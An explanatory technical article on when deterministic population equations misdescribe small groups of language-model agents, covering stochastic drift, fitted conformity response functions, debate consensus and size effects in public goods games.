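# When deterministic population models mislead about small groups of AI agents

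## What a deterministic population model is and what it leaves out

A deterministic population model is an equation for how the choices in a group of interacting agents change over time. It tracks the fraction of the group making each choice instead of tracking individuals, and it leaves out chance, so each set of starting fractions leads to exactly one future. Biologists, economists and physicists have long used such equations for animals, traders and particles. Researchers now also apply them to AI agents, mostly programs built on large language models that read and answer one another's output. The equations are exact only in the limit of infinitely many agents, but many deployed groups of AI agents have between three and a few hundred members.

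In a simple example, ten agents do the same job, each using one of two methods, A or B. Five start with each method. Every so often, one agent compares its results with another's and may switch to the other's method. Method A works slightly better, so an agent using B switches with probability 0.525 after comparing results with an agent using A, and an agent using A switches with probability 0.475 after comparing results with an agent using B. Agents never invent a third method or return to one that the whole group has dropped.

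Of a hundred such groups, about 62 end with all ten agents on A, and the other 38 end with all ten on B, the worse method. A group takes about 127 comparisons on average, or 13 per agent, to become unanimous. The corresponding equation predicts the same course for all hundred groups. A's share rises smoothly from 50 per cent towards 100 per cent, and has reached only about 65 per cent by the time the average group of ten is unanimous. The curve also differs from the average of the runs, in which A's final share is 62 per cent. The equation is the same for 1,000 agents, 500 on each method, but there it is an excellent guide because the chance that B wins is far below one in a billion.

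Real language models behave in a similar way. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in a naming game, in which agents repeatedly propose a label for the same thing, here Dog or Cat, and learn from one another's proposals. With 8 agents, the runs differed widely, including in which label won. With 800 agents, a weak asymmetry between the labels was enough to make Cat win consistently.

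*Population size*, N, is the number of agents whose choices can influence one another, directly or through others. It can be much larger than the *interaction group*, n, which is the number of agents who meet in one round of a game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), for example, language models play in groups of six and contribute towards a shared target. The paper computes which model would spread in a population of 6 and in a population of 30. The interaction group is six in both cases, but in the smaller population it includes every agent, while in the larger one each agent's five partners are drawn at random from the 29 others.

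A *response function* gives the probability that an agent makes a particular choice, given what it has seen others do. For the ten agents above, it consists of the two switching probabilities. *Bias* is a systematic pull toward one option, however weak; here it is the gap between 0.525 and 0.475. *Fixation* happens when one option takes over the whole population. An option's fixation probability is its chance of doing so from a given start, which is 0.62 for A in the example.

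*Random drift* is change in the shares caused only by chance in who meets whom and what the agents sample. (Mathematicians who write about random processes often use "drift" for the systematic part of the motion instead.) Language models have a source of random drift that the ten agents lack. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers but sends only one, sampled from those probabilities. Tanaka shows the effect of this sampling in a simplified model of the naming game. If agents with no preference could send each other their full probabilities, an evenly split population would stay evenly split forever. When they send a single sampled word instead, the listener treats a chance draw as evidence and passes it on, and the population moves toward agreement on a label that no agent preferred.

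### From copying to the replicator equation

An equation for shares rests on a rule for individuals, and the derivation shows where chance drops out. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, start from agents who copy one another. Suppose that j of the N agents use A, so that A's share is x = j/N. At each step one agent, picked at random, compares itself with another random agent. If the other agent's payoff exceeds its own by Δ, it copies the other with probability

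1/(1 + exp(−wΔ)).

The number w is the *imitation strength*. At w = 0, payoffs have no effect and the agent copies half the time. When w is large, the agent almost always copies an agent with a higher payoff and almost never copies one with a lower payoff. The ten agents above have wΔ = 0.1.

From here on let Δ stand for A's payoff minus B's. The number of A-users rises by one only if the agent that does the comparing uses B (probability 1 − x), the agent it looks at uses A (probability x), and it then copies. The number falls by one in the mirror case. So in a single comparison

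- the chance of one more A-user is x(1−x)/(1 + exp(−wΔ));
- the chance of one fewer is x(1−x)/(1 + exp(wΔ)).

Subtracting gives the expected change in the number of A-users, and the difference of the two fractions simplifies to a hyperbolic tangent: x(1−x)·tanh(wΔ/2). Each switch moves the share by 1/N. If one unit of time holds N comparisons, which is one per agent on average, the two factors of N cancel, and the expected motion is

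dx/dt = x(1−x)·tanh(wΔ/2).

Population size has vanished from the equation. Nothing in it can distinguish ten agents from ten million.

For small w the tangent is close to wΔ/2, and the equation becomes dx/dt = (w/2)·x(1−x)Δ. This has the same form as the *replicator equation*, the standard model of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average: dx/dt = x(π_A − π̄), where π_A is the payoff of A and π̄ is the population average. With two options, π̄ = xπ_A + (1−x)π_B, so π_A − π̄ = (1−x)Δ and the right-hand side is x(1−x)Δ. The copying agents therefore follow the replicator equation at w/2 times the speed.

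The match holds only while imitation is weak, as *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) also notes for this copying rule. At wΔ = 0.1, the replicator form's speed differs from the exact speed by less than 0.1 per cent. At wΔ = 10, the replicator form is five times too fast, because a copying probability cannot exceed one however large the payoff gap.

Other individual rules lead to other equations. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2005) compares two such rules. When the probability of copying another agent rises linearly with the payoff difference, the large-population limit is the standard replicator equation. In the Moran process, where agents reproduce in proportion to payoff and each offspring replaces a random agent, the limit is an "adjusted" replicator equation, which divides the speed by a quantity that depends on the average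 payoff. The two equations pass through the same states at different speeds in a single population with two strategies, but they can behave quite differently in games between two populations. An analyst who chooses the standard replicator equation is therefore assuming something about how the agents revise their choices.

Payoff comparison is not the only basis for a deterministic approximation either. In a *mean-field equation* every agent responds to the population average, and the response can come from measurement. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) builds one for language models in a naming game:

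dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory of past rounds is in state k, and P_k(i,j) is the chance that a meeting between an agent in state i and one in state j produces state k. The paper uses this equation to explain why large populations have predictable outcomes. Its resting points were nearly always full consensus on one word. For some models and word pairs, only consensus on the stronger word was stable. For others, consensus on either word was stable, so the outcome the equation predicts depends on the starting point.

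### The size of the omitted term

The derivation kept the expected change and threw away the scatter around it. To put the scatter back, note that a comparison moves the share by 1/N in one direction or the other with total probability x(1−x), so for weak imitation its variance is very nearly x(1−x)/N². A unit of time holds N comparisons, and their variances add up to x(1−x)/N. The fuller equation, as Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco give it, is therefore

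dx/dt = x(1−x)·tanh(wΔ/2) + √(x(1−x)/N)·ξ,

where ξ is random noise with mean zero and variance one. At x = 1/2 the factor in front of the noise is 0.158 for N = 10 and 0.016 for N = 1,000. It shrinks as 1/√N, so a hundred times as many agents cut the noise only tenfold.

In the opening example, the systematic term is 0.0125 at x = 1/2, so A's advantage moves its share by about one percentage point while each agent makes one comparison. Over the same period, chance moves the share by about 16 points in the group of ten. Systematic motion grows in proportion to time and random motion in proportion to the square root of time, so the systematic motion eventually becomes as large as the random motion. With 1,000 agents, this takes fewer than two comparisons per agent. With ten agents it would take about 160 comparisons per agent, but the average group of that size is unanimous after 13.

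The noise also explains why the equation doesn't match the average of the runs. The average speed of A's advance depends on the average of x(1−x) over all runs, which falls as the runs spread out toward 0 and 1, even if their average share stays near one half. A group that is already unanimous for B, for example, makes no further progress toward A. The deterministic equation ignores this spread because it calculates x(1−x) from the average share, so it overestimates the progress of the favoured option.

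The random term can matter even when N is large, because a small amount of noise can outweigh a weak enough bias. *Scaling Limits for Moran Processes on Metric Strategy Spaces* (Almi, Durastanti and colleagues, 2026) works out the limits for the Moran process, with w now standing for the weight of payoffs in reproduction. Whether randomness remains in the limit depends on the product of w and N. If the product grows without bound, the limit is a pure replicator equation. If w shrinks as fast as 1/N, selection and random drift both remain, and if it shrinks faster, only random drift remains. For the copying agents, the corresponding product, wΔN, is 1 in the group of ten and 100 in the group of a thousand.

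In the replicator equation, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the speed of the dynamics, so analysts tend to treat payoff scale as a choice of units. In a finite group, it also changes each strategy's chance of taking over. Doubling the payoffs in the opening example raises A's chance of taking over the ten agents from 62 to 73 per cent. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) likewise describes payoff scale as neutral in the deterministic equation but acting through imitation strength in a finite population.

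The same work also gives reason for caution about the copying rule. As the stakes rose, the finite-population copying model moved toward defection, while the pooled choices of five language models moved toward cooperation. The paper notes that the copying model describes selection among rules, whereas the agents never changed theirs, so the comparison does not refute the model where such selection occurs. But an analyst still has to establish how a given set of agents responds before using any formula based on imitation.

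### What the limit theorems guarantee

Mathematicians have proved that the scatter disappears as N grows, in a precise and limited sense. The founding result dates from 1970, when Kurtz's *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump markov processes* studied deterministic equations as approximations to discrete random processes. For population games, the result applies to any tolerance ε and any fixed time window of length T. If the starting share converges to a fixed value as N grows, the probability that the real share strays from the equation's solution by more than ε at any moment in the window tends to zero.

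*Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) gives the reason informally. Each step moves the share by only about 1/N, so the switching probabilities barely change over a short stretch of time, even one that contains many steps. By the law of large numbers, those steps add up to roughly their expected total, and a finite window consists of finitely many such stretches.

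Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, sharpened the result. Over a fixed time window, and for a large enough population size N, the probability of straying from the deterministic path by ε is at most a constant times exp(−cε²N), for some positive c. This does not establish that the error is exponentially small for a group of fifty, because the bound holds only above some population size, and the statement gives neither that size nor c.

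Kara and Martins (2023), in *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability*, give a version with every constant written out, which shows how little we can learn about small groups from a general theorem. For the copying agents of the opening example, with a tolerance of ten percentage points and a window of ten comparisons per agent, the theorem's conditions require tens of millions of agents. The random term gives a far more useful estimate. Over those ten comparisons the share moves randomly by about 0.5·√(10/N), so keeping 95 per cent of runs within ten points throughout takes a little over a thousand agents, which is still more than most deployed groups have.

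All of these statements apply to a fixed time window as N grows. An analyst usually has the reverse situation, a fixed number of agents that may run for a very long time, and the answer there can be the opposite. The simplest example is copying between methods with equal payoffs. The deterministic equation is dx/dt = 0, so a population that starts half and half stays there. In the real process, the chance that two randomly picked agents use different methods starts at 1/2 and decays as ½·exp(−t/N), where t is the number of comparisons per agent.

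| Population | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents | 0.18 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 100 agents | 0.45 | 0.18 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 agents | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Deterministic equation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The numbers approach the equation's answer down each column, as Kurtz's theorem guarantees, but fall to zero along each row, for every population size. Letting N go to infinity first gives permanent disagreement, while letting t go to infinity first gives certain agreement. In this case the deterministic model is accurate while t is much smaller than N and useless once t is much larger.

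Benaïm and Weibull point out that a finite population ends up on a single option with probability one, even when payoffs differ, if agents sometimes abandon an option that others also use and never switch to one that nobody currently uses. This holds whatever the deterministic equation predicts. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco illustrate this with the snowdrift game, in which the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player. The replicator equation predicts a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors from any mixed start, but a finite group of copiers always ends up as all cooperators or all defectors.

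How much this matters in practice depends on what holds the population in place. Without a payoff difference, nothing holds it, and the population becomes unanimous after a time proportional to N. Where the equation has a stable state that pulls the population back, Benaïm and Weibull prove that the time to escape grows exponentially with N, and they remark that the eventual escape may matter little in practice for large populations. For small groups, the escape time can be short enough to matter and must be calculated separately. However, Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, show that some stable mixed states of the replicator equation have no lasting counterpart in the Moran process, a finite-population model, even when N is large.

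The condition that nobody adopts an unused option is worth checking for language models, because they may produce a word or action that no other agent is currently using. If they do so even rarely, unanimity is no longer permanent. The group can then move from one near-consensus to another, and the useful quantities are how much time it spends near each and how often it switches.

### Three ways in which group size can matter

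Small groups can behave differently from large ones because of chance, because group size changes the agents' responses or incentives, or because size comes with limits on who meets whom. Finding a difference between small and large groups is therefore not enough to show that chance caused it. Each explanation calls for a different correction.

If chance is the cause, each agent follows the same rule at every N and only the scatter changes. Tanaka's naming game fits this case well, because agents meet in random pairs whether there are 8 or 800 of them. The correction is to keep the response function and restore the random term, or to simulate the finite group directly. But chance can also change the average motion. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert found that the Moran process has a critical population size in a cyclic game between two populations. The average motion is toward an even mixture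 of strategies above that size, as in the deterministic limit, but toward the extremes below it.

The limit theorems do not cover agents whose responses change with population size. Benaïm and Weibull assume that switching probabilities depend on the shares and not on N, and they say explicitly that this rules out such agents. Language models can break the assumption. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports response functions for three models at five sizes from 20 to 500 agents. The functions kept the same general shape, but as size increased, the tendency to follow the majority stayed level or rose slightly, while the bias toward one of the two opinions tended to weaken. Adding noise to an equation fitted at N = 50 would not reproduce these changes, so the analyst has to measure the responses again at the size of interest.

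Incentives can change with population size N even when the agents and the rules of the game stay the same. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, agents sit at tables of six. Suppose half the population is model A, which contributes a lot, and half is model B, which contributes little. With N = 6, each A-agent sits with two other A-agents and each B-agent sits with three, so the low contributors always have one more high-contributing tablemate. With N = 30, an A-agent has 2.41 A-tablemates on average and a B-agent has 2.59, so the gap shrinks to 0.17. The gap exists because no agent can be its own tablemate, which matters more when each agent is a sixth of the population. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* notes that moving from 6 to 30 changes both the make-up of the tables and the course of fixation, so a difference between the two populations does not measure chance alone.

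When agents have limited contact with one another, a larger group may not be safer to describe with an equation. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, replaced language-model agents with simple fitted rules and asked when one average agent can stand in for the whole society. The answer depends mainly on what each agent sees. When all agents react to the same population-wide signal, the error of the averaged, or mean-field, model falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. When agents react to a feed shared only within their own community, the error depends on the number of communities, and adding members to each does not remove it. When agents see only their neighbours in a network, the error depends on the pattern of connections. A mean-field equation may therefore suit a thousand agents in four closed communities no better than a much smaller group, and the analyst needs a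 model that represents the communities.

The sections below follow the order in which an analyst would make the checks. The analyst first measures how the agents respond and whether their responses change with group size, because every later calculation uses these measurements. The analyst can then test whether chance or bias decides the winner, compute takeover probabilities where payoffs depend on what others do, and estimate how long a group stays in the state the equation predicts. Agents that plan or learn need further tools, such as mean-field games, and agents that share a model or a source of information may act like a smaller number of independent agents. Repeating the test at several group sizes then shows whether the calculations hold and which deployment sizes a safety analysis should cover.

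## Measuring how agents respond to one another, and whether group size changes it

An analyst can measure a language model's response function without running a group. The model receives its peers' opinions as text, so the analyst can make them up instead of collecting them from real agents. The analyst writes prompts that describe many possible states of a group of a given size, from everyone on one side to everyone on the other, and sends each prompt many times. The response function at that size is the share of answers that pick a given option, plotted against the state of the group.

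### Fitting the curve

Suppose that agents choose between two opinions, A and B. The *lead*, m, is the share holding A minus the share holding B, so it runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0.2 for a 60-40 split. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *Language Understanding as a Constraint on Consensus Size in LLM Societies*, found that the answers of most language models they tested follow one S-shaped curve:

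P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

P(m) is the probability that an agent picks A. The *majority force*, β, sets how steep the curve is. At β = 0 the agent picks A half the time, whatever it sees, and at very large β it joins even a narrow majority. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet tend to line up with one another.

Solving for β gives β = ln[P/(1−P)]/(2m). An agent that sees a 60-40 split and picks the majority 64.6 per cent of the time has β = 0.60/0.4 = 1.5.

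A single split gives a poor estimate of β. With 100 answers at 60-40, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ±1, so the estimate for an agent whose true value is 1.5 could fall anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. That range covers groups that never settle on a majority and groups that nearly always do. Lopsided splits give more information about β. If the curve has the right shape, 400 answers spread evenly over splits of 60-40, 70-30, 80-20 and 90-10 narrow the margin to about ±0.3, compared with ±0.5 for 400 answers at 60-40 alone.

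Where the model's provider reveals token probabilities, one call can replace hundreds. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told a model how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim and asked it to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. They then read the raw scores the model gave to the first token of each word. If the score for ADOPT exceeds the score for DECLINE by g, the probability of adopting is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), and βm is g/2. A gap of 0.6 at a 60-40 split gives β = 1.5 again. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* also works from token probabilities, in a naming game. If a model reasons before it answers, the analyst still has to collect many complete answers, because the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning the model has just sampled.

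Most agents also lean toward one option. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* adds a bias h to the formula:

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

The quantity ½ ln[P/(1−P)] then equals βm + βh, which is linear in m, so an ordinary logistic regression can recover both β and h. An agent with β = 1.5 that picks A 57.4 per cent of the time at an even split has h = 0.1, and becomes indifferent only when B leads 55 to 45. The formula fitted almost all combinations of nine models and one hundred opinion pairs. De Marzo and colleagues had removed the bias by using the meaningless names k and z and swapping them at random between calls. This isolates β, but agents choosing between real options are still biased, so an analyst predicting their behaviour has to include h.

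The values of β and h depend on the prompt as well as the model. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, five wordings of the introductory sentence all gave curves of the same general shape, but β and h changed enough that an opinion pair could have two stable outcomes under one wording and only one under another. For Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, De Marzo and colleagues found that two of the five wordings gave a curve that the formula describes poorly. What the prompt says about the agent and its peers has even larger effects. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiments on two small open models, an agent had even odds of adopting a plausible claim when three peers described as experts supported it, but it took more than nine peers when they were described as unreliable. An agent told to be credulous adopted a claim after one endorsement, while one told to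 be sceptical and independent rejected it even when all ten peers had accepted it.

An agent's response can also depend on its own current opinion. De Marzo and colleagues leave that opinion out of the prompt, so their agents have no tendency to stick with what they said before. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a separate curve for agents that already held the belief and found that they rarely gave it up once most of their peers shared it. If deployed agents can see their own previous answers, the analyst needs two response functions, one for each current opinion.

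Some agents give a number instead of choosing between two options. For opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) shows an agent a range of neighbours' opinions and regresses the agent's updated opinion on them. The slope then has the same role as β here.

### What β = 1.5 predicts for ten agents and for fifty

Suppose now that agents update one at a time, and that each responds to the lead m in the whole group. The average opinion of an agent that has just updated, counting A as 1 and B as −1, is 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm). It replaces the opinion of a randomly picked agent, which averages m. With one update per agent in each unit of time, the mean-field equation is

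dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m.

The lead m stops changing when m = tanh(βm). An even split (m = 0) always satisfies this, but it is unstable when β exceeds 1. At β = 1.5, a lead of 0.2 grows because new opinions average 0.29, while a lead of 0.9 shrinks because they average 0.87. The lead settles at 0.86, with 93 per cent of the group holding one opinion and 7 per cent the other. When β is below 1, every lead shrinks and the group returns to an even split.

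The equation predicts a 93 per cent majority for every group size, but in a group of ten the remaining 7 per cent is less than one agent. A small group can therefore reach unanimity by ordinary chance, while a larger group has to wait for a rare coincidence. Exact calculation for the random process, with β = 1.5 and an even split at the start, gives these results:

| Agents | Average dissenters according to the equation | Updates per agent before first unanimity, on average | Share of time unanimous in a long run |
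|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 5 | 51% |
| 50 | 3.5 | 19 | 5% |
| 100 | 7 | 111 | 0.3% |

In a run of ten updates per agent, ten agents usually become unanimous and fifty usually do not. Fifty agents instead hover around three or four dissenters. Even the ten do not stay unanimous, because an agent that sees everyone else on one side still picks the other 5 per cent of the time. (How often such a group switches from one majority to the other is a separate calculation, which comes later.)

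De Marzo and colleagues generalized this result, finding that ordinary fluctuations are large enough to carry the group from its resting point to m = 1 only if β exceeds roughly (ln N)/2. Counting dissenters gives the same formula. Near unanimity, each agent dissents with a probability of about exp(−2β), so about N·exp(−2β) agents dissent at any time, and this number falls below one when β passes (ln N)/2. The threshold is 1.15 for ten agents and 1.96 for fifty. For agents with β = 1.5, the largest group that ordinary fluctuations can carry to m = 1 has exp(3), or about 20, members.

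This argument holds even if agents behave the same way in larger groups. With a fixed β, unanimity becomes harder as N grows because more agents have to agree at the same moment. If β also falls as N grows, the limit occurs at a smaller N.

### Whether longer lists weaken the majority force

De Marzo and colleagues found that β falls as group size N increases. They gave each agent a list of all the others, under random names, with the opinion each supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Groups began evenly split. They compared ten models, all from 2024 or earlier and since superseded. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs with 50 agents, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B never did. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, tended to have a higher β (correlation 0.75).

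For every model tested at several group sizes, β declined as the group grew. The weaker models reached low values with a few tens of agents, while the strongest still clearly followed the majority at N = 1,000. Since β falls and the threshold (ln N)/2 rises, the two cross at a critical group size, above which unanimity becomes very unlikely. The 2025 revision puts this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The original version used the weaker condition β = 1, which gave about 50 for Llama 3 70B. That condition marks the loss of any lasting majority, so it always gives a larger number than the unanimity condition.

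Two years later, Itkin repeated the measurement with the same prompt on six models and proposed that the critical size reflects how well a model reads a long list. All six models recognised a 75-25 majority perfectly at every list length. The decline in β came entirely from narrow majorities, which some models followed less reliably as the list grew. When Itkin added the totals for each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's β no longer declined with N. DeepSeek's β was already flat at about 1.9 without the totals, and adding them did not change it.

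De Marzo and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation. They asked the same models to name the more frequent letter in a sequence of k's and z's, with no mention of friends or opinions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which barely follows majorities in the opinion task, was right 80 per cent of the time on nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters, slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. No model's accuracy fell rapidly as the sequences got longer. They concluded that the social framing of the prompt matters as well as the ability to count.

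The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the two explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo can identify the majority and still not follow it, so counting ability does not determine the level of β. For GPT-4o, the decline in β with N can disappear when the prompt includes the count. In Itkin's control, where GPT-4o only had to report which opinion was more common, its accuracy did not decline with N either. This suggests that GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when asked to, but does so less reliably when asked to choose an opinion to support. Whatever the exact mechanism, agents that see a list of votes and agents that see a running total can have different response functions, and the difference can grow with group size.

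Newer models do not show the same weakening. In Itkin's test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even narrow majorities without error at every length. The three models measured at several group sizes in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* also showed no such decline. Within model families in that study, larger models tended to follow the majority more strongly than smaller ones.

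Itkin lists the critical size of models with a flat β as infinite. This size is defined by the condition β = 1, so an infinite value means that a group of any size keeps a lasting majority, not that it becomes unanimous. With DeepSeek's β of 1.9, the mean-field equation predicts a majority of about 97 per cent, but the limit for unanimity is exp(3.8), or about 45 agents. Itkin's finite values of about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo do not contradict the 80 and 1,000 of De Marzo and colleagues, because the two sets of values are based on different conditions. Analysts should check which condition defines a reported "critical size", since a safety rule that needs every agent to agree and one that needs a stable majority will fail at very different sizes.

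### Debates among three to eleven agents

Deployed groups often resemble a committee more than a crowd. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question independently, see one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied groups of 3 to 11 agents with a model of the same family as the one above. For two options and identical agents, it is

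m(t+1) = tanh{[λz·m(t) + h]/T} + noise.

Here m(t) is the lead after round t, z is the number of other agents whose answers each agent sees, λ is the influence of each of those answers, h is the agents' bias, and T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. The noise comes from having few agents and is of order 1/√z. λz/T corresponds to β. Without noise or bias, a consensus forms once λz/T exceeds 1.

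In a very large group, that change is abrupt. There is no lead below the threshold, and just above it a lead appears and grows quickly. Small groups have no sharp boundary, because chance produces a lead even among agents that ignore one another. If agents choose by coin toss, the average lead in either direction is 0.25 for eleven agents and 0.03 for a thousand. The table shows this more gradual change for ten unbiased agents that update one at a time, using the response function from the previous examples.

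| Majority force β | Size of lead in the mean-field equation | Average size of lead with ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

For ten agents, the equation is quite accurate when β is well above the threshold of 1 and badly wrong at or below it. At β = 1 it predicts an even split, but the typical group of ten has about three-quarters of its members on one side. So β < 1 doesn't guarantee that a small group will stay divided.

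Okawa looked for this gradual change in real debates. In one task, the agents chose between two neutral symbols, and in another they assigned a job to Jane or John. Neither task had a correct answer, so any consensus reflected bias. Okawa could also add a bias of known size by raising the score of one answer's token. At low temperatures, even a weak bias led to near-unanimous agreement within a few rounds, and the consensus weakened gradually as the temperature rose. The results resemble the model's prediction for 11 agents, whereas for 1,000 agents it predicts a much sharper change. This is consistent with the change being smoother in small groups, although a stricter test would vary the number of language models and keep everything else fixed.

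To estimate λ and h, Okawa recorded the lead before and after each round and chose the values that best predicted the later lead from the earlier one. At T = 1.2, the fitted equations reproduced the final lead of 11-agent debates within the experimental uncertainty in most cases. Llama models and the base version of Qwen had little gender bias but clear conformity, and DeepSeek V3 had the strongest conformity. The GPT models had a negative λ, meaning they leaned slightly away from the majority they saw.

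In Okawa's equation, the temperature T divides the bias as well as the social influence, so low temperatures can produce agreement among agents that have no effect on one another. An agent with a bias of h = 0.2 and no social influence (λ = 0) picks its favoured option 60 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 98 per cent of the time at T = 0.1. At the lower temperature, a group of such agents would appear to have reached a strong consensus even if none of them had read the others' answers. To find out whether debate itself creates the agreement, an analyst should compare the debate with the same agents answering alone at the same temperature.

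De Marzo and colleagues also found that temperature had no substantial effect on the response functions they measured at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Under Okawa's equation, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 should have cut β to a fifth. The difference may arise because De Marzo and colleagues reshuffled the list and renamed the agents before every call. If a model's answer is nearly certain for any one version of the list but varies between versions, most of the randomness comes from the reshuffling and renaming, so temperature has little effect. Raising the temperature may therefore weaken consensus in one deployment and do almost nothing in another.

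Mixed groups provided a better test of the fitted equations. Okawa estimated the parameters of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek from debates among three copies of the same model, then used them to predict debates among one copy of each, and the predictions were close. As the added bias varied, the final lead ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. The range was narrower because a mixed group's response is the average of several curves that rise at different places, which makes it less steep than the individual curves. Mixing temperatures helped in a similar way. On two more realistic tasks, recommending investments and judging the quality of chatbot answers, groups of agents with slightly different temperatures ended with less bias and performed better than groups with a single temperature.

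### Two opposite assumptions about group size

In Okawa's equation, each additional answer an agent sees adds a fixed amount of influence, so the effective β grows in proportion to the number of answers. De Marzo and colleagues instead measured a β that falls as the list of answers grows. Suppose that λ = 0.15 and T = 1 in Okawa's equation. An agent that sees ten others then has an effective β of 1.5, and one that sees four others has 0.6, which is too low for a lasting majority in the deterministic equation. In a group of fifty, each agent sees 49 others and has an effective β above 7, which would make the group unanimous almost at once. An analyst who assumed that β stays at 1.5 or declines would expect the group of fifty to keep several dissenters.

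The two assumptions differ in what agents react to. If agents count votes, a 30-20 split should be five times as persuasive as a 6-4 split, because its margin is ten votes rather than two. If they react to proportions, the two splits should be equally persuasive. The evidence does not favour one rule for all group sizes. Okawa found weaker consensus when each agent saw fewer of the others, as vote counting predicts. But an agent that sees only two or three peers also gets a noisier impression of the group, which would weaken consensus even if agents reacted to proportions. Because λ and z enter the equation only as a product, a fit to debates of 11 agents cannot show how influence would change with 50. Banerjee and Moghaddas avoid the question by converting the opinions of an agent's neighbours to a count out of ten, however many neighbours it has.

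Influence may grow as the first few agents are added and then level off or decline, but nobody has measured one model with one prompt in groups ranging from three agents to several hundred. Until someone does, any formula for how β depends on N is a guess, and of the two published guesses, one has β increasing with N and the other has it decreasing.

### When size changes the incentives

The agents so far had no payoffs, so a larger group could affect them only through what they read. In many deployments agents also share costs and benefits, and then size changes what each of them stands to gain. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this in three games, each lasting 20 rounds, in which every player either cooperates or defects:

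- In the public goods game, a player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the total contribution and divides it equally among all n players.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half of the players give up one unit each.
- In the common resource game, players harvest from a stock that regrows fully if everyone shows restraint and disappears if everyone harvests intensively.

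The public goods game shows the effect of size most clearly. In a group of n players, a player who contributes one unit gets back 2/n of it. That return is 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64, so the player loses half the unit in the smaller group and almost all of it in the larger one. The group as a whole receives two units for each one contributed, whatever its size. In the collective risk game, a contribution benefits the player only if it takes the group over the threshold. If each of the other players contributes with probability one half, the chance of that is 38 per cent with 4 players and about 10 per cent with 64.

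Willis and colleagues asked each of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into code. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group, which gave 512 strategies of each kind per model and game. They then ran the code instead of querying a model in every round, so simulating large groups took little compute. Each program received the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, which avoided the problem of reading long lists.

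In the first experiment, strategies from a single model played together in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with varying proportions of selfish and collective strategies. Group size mattered more in some games than in others. In the collective risk game, groups with a selfish majority did worse the larger they were, for all three models. In the common resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of 4 whatever the mixture, so a developer who tested only that size would have missed their failure in groups of 64, where they achieved only half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was meant to serve the group.

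In a second experiment, Willis and colleagues added imitation. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on one of the models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, the assistants played in random groups of 4 or of 64, and users then compared payoffs and sometimes copied each other's choice of model and attitude. Users copied according to the rule from the previous section, with imitation strength w = 1 and payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. The results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, were as follows.

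| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

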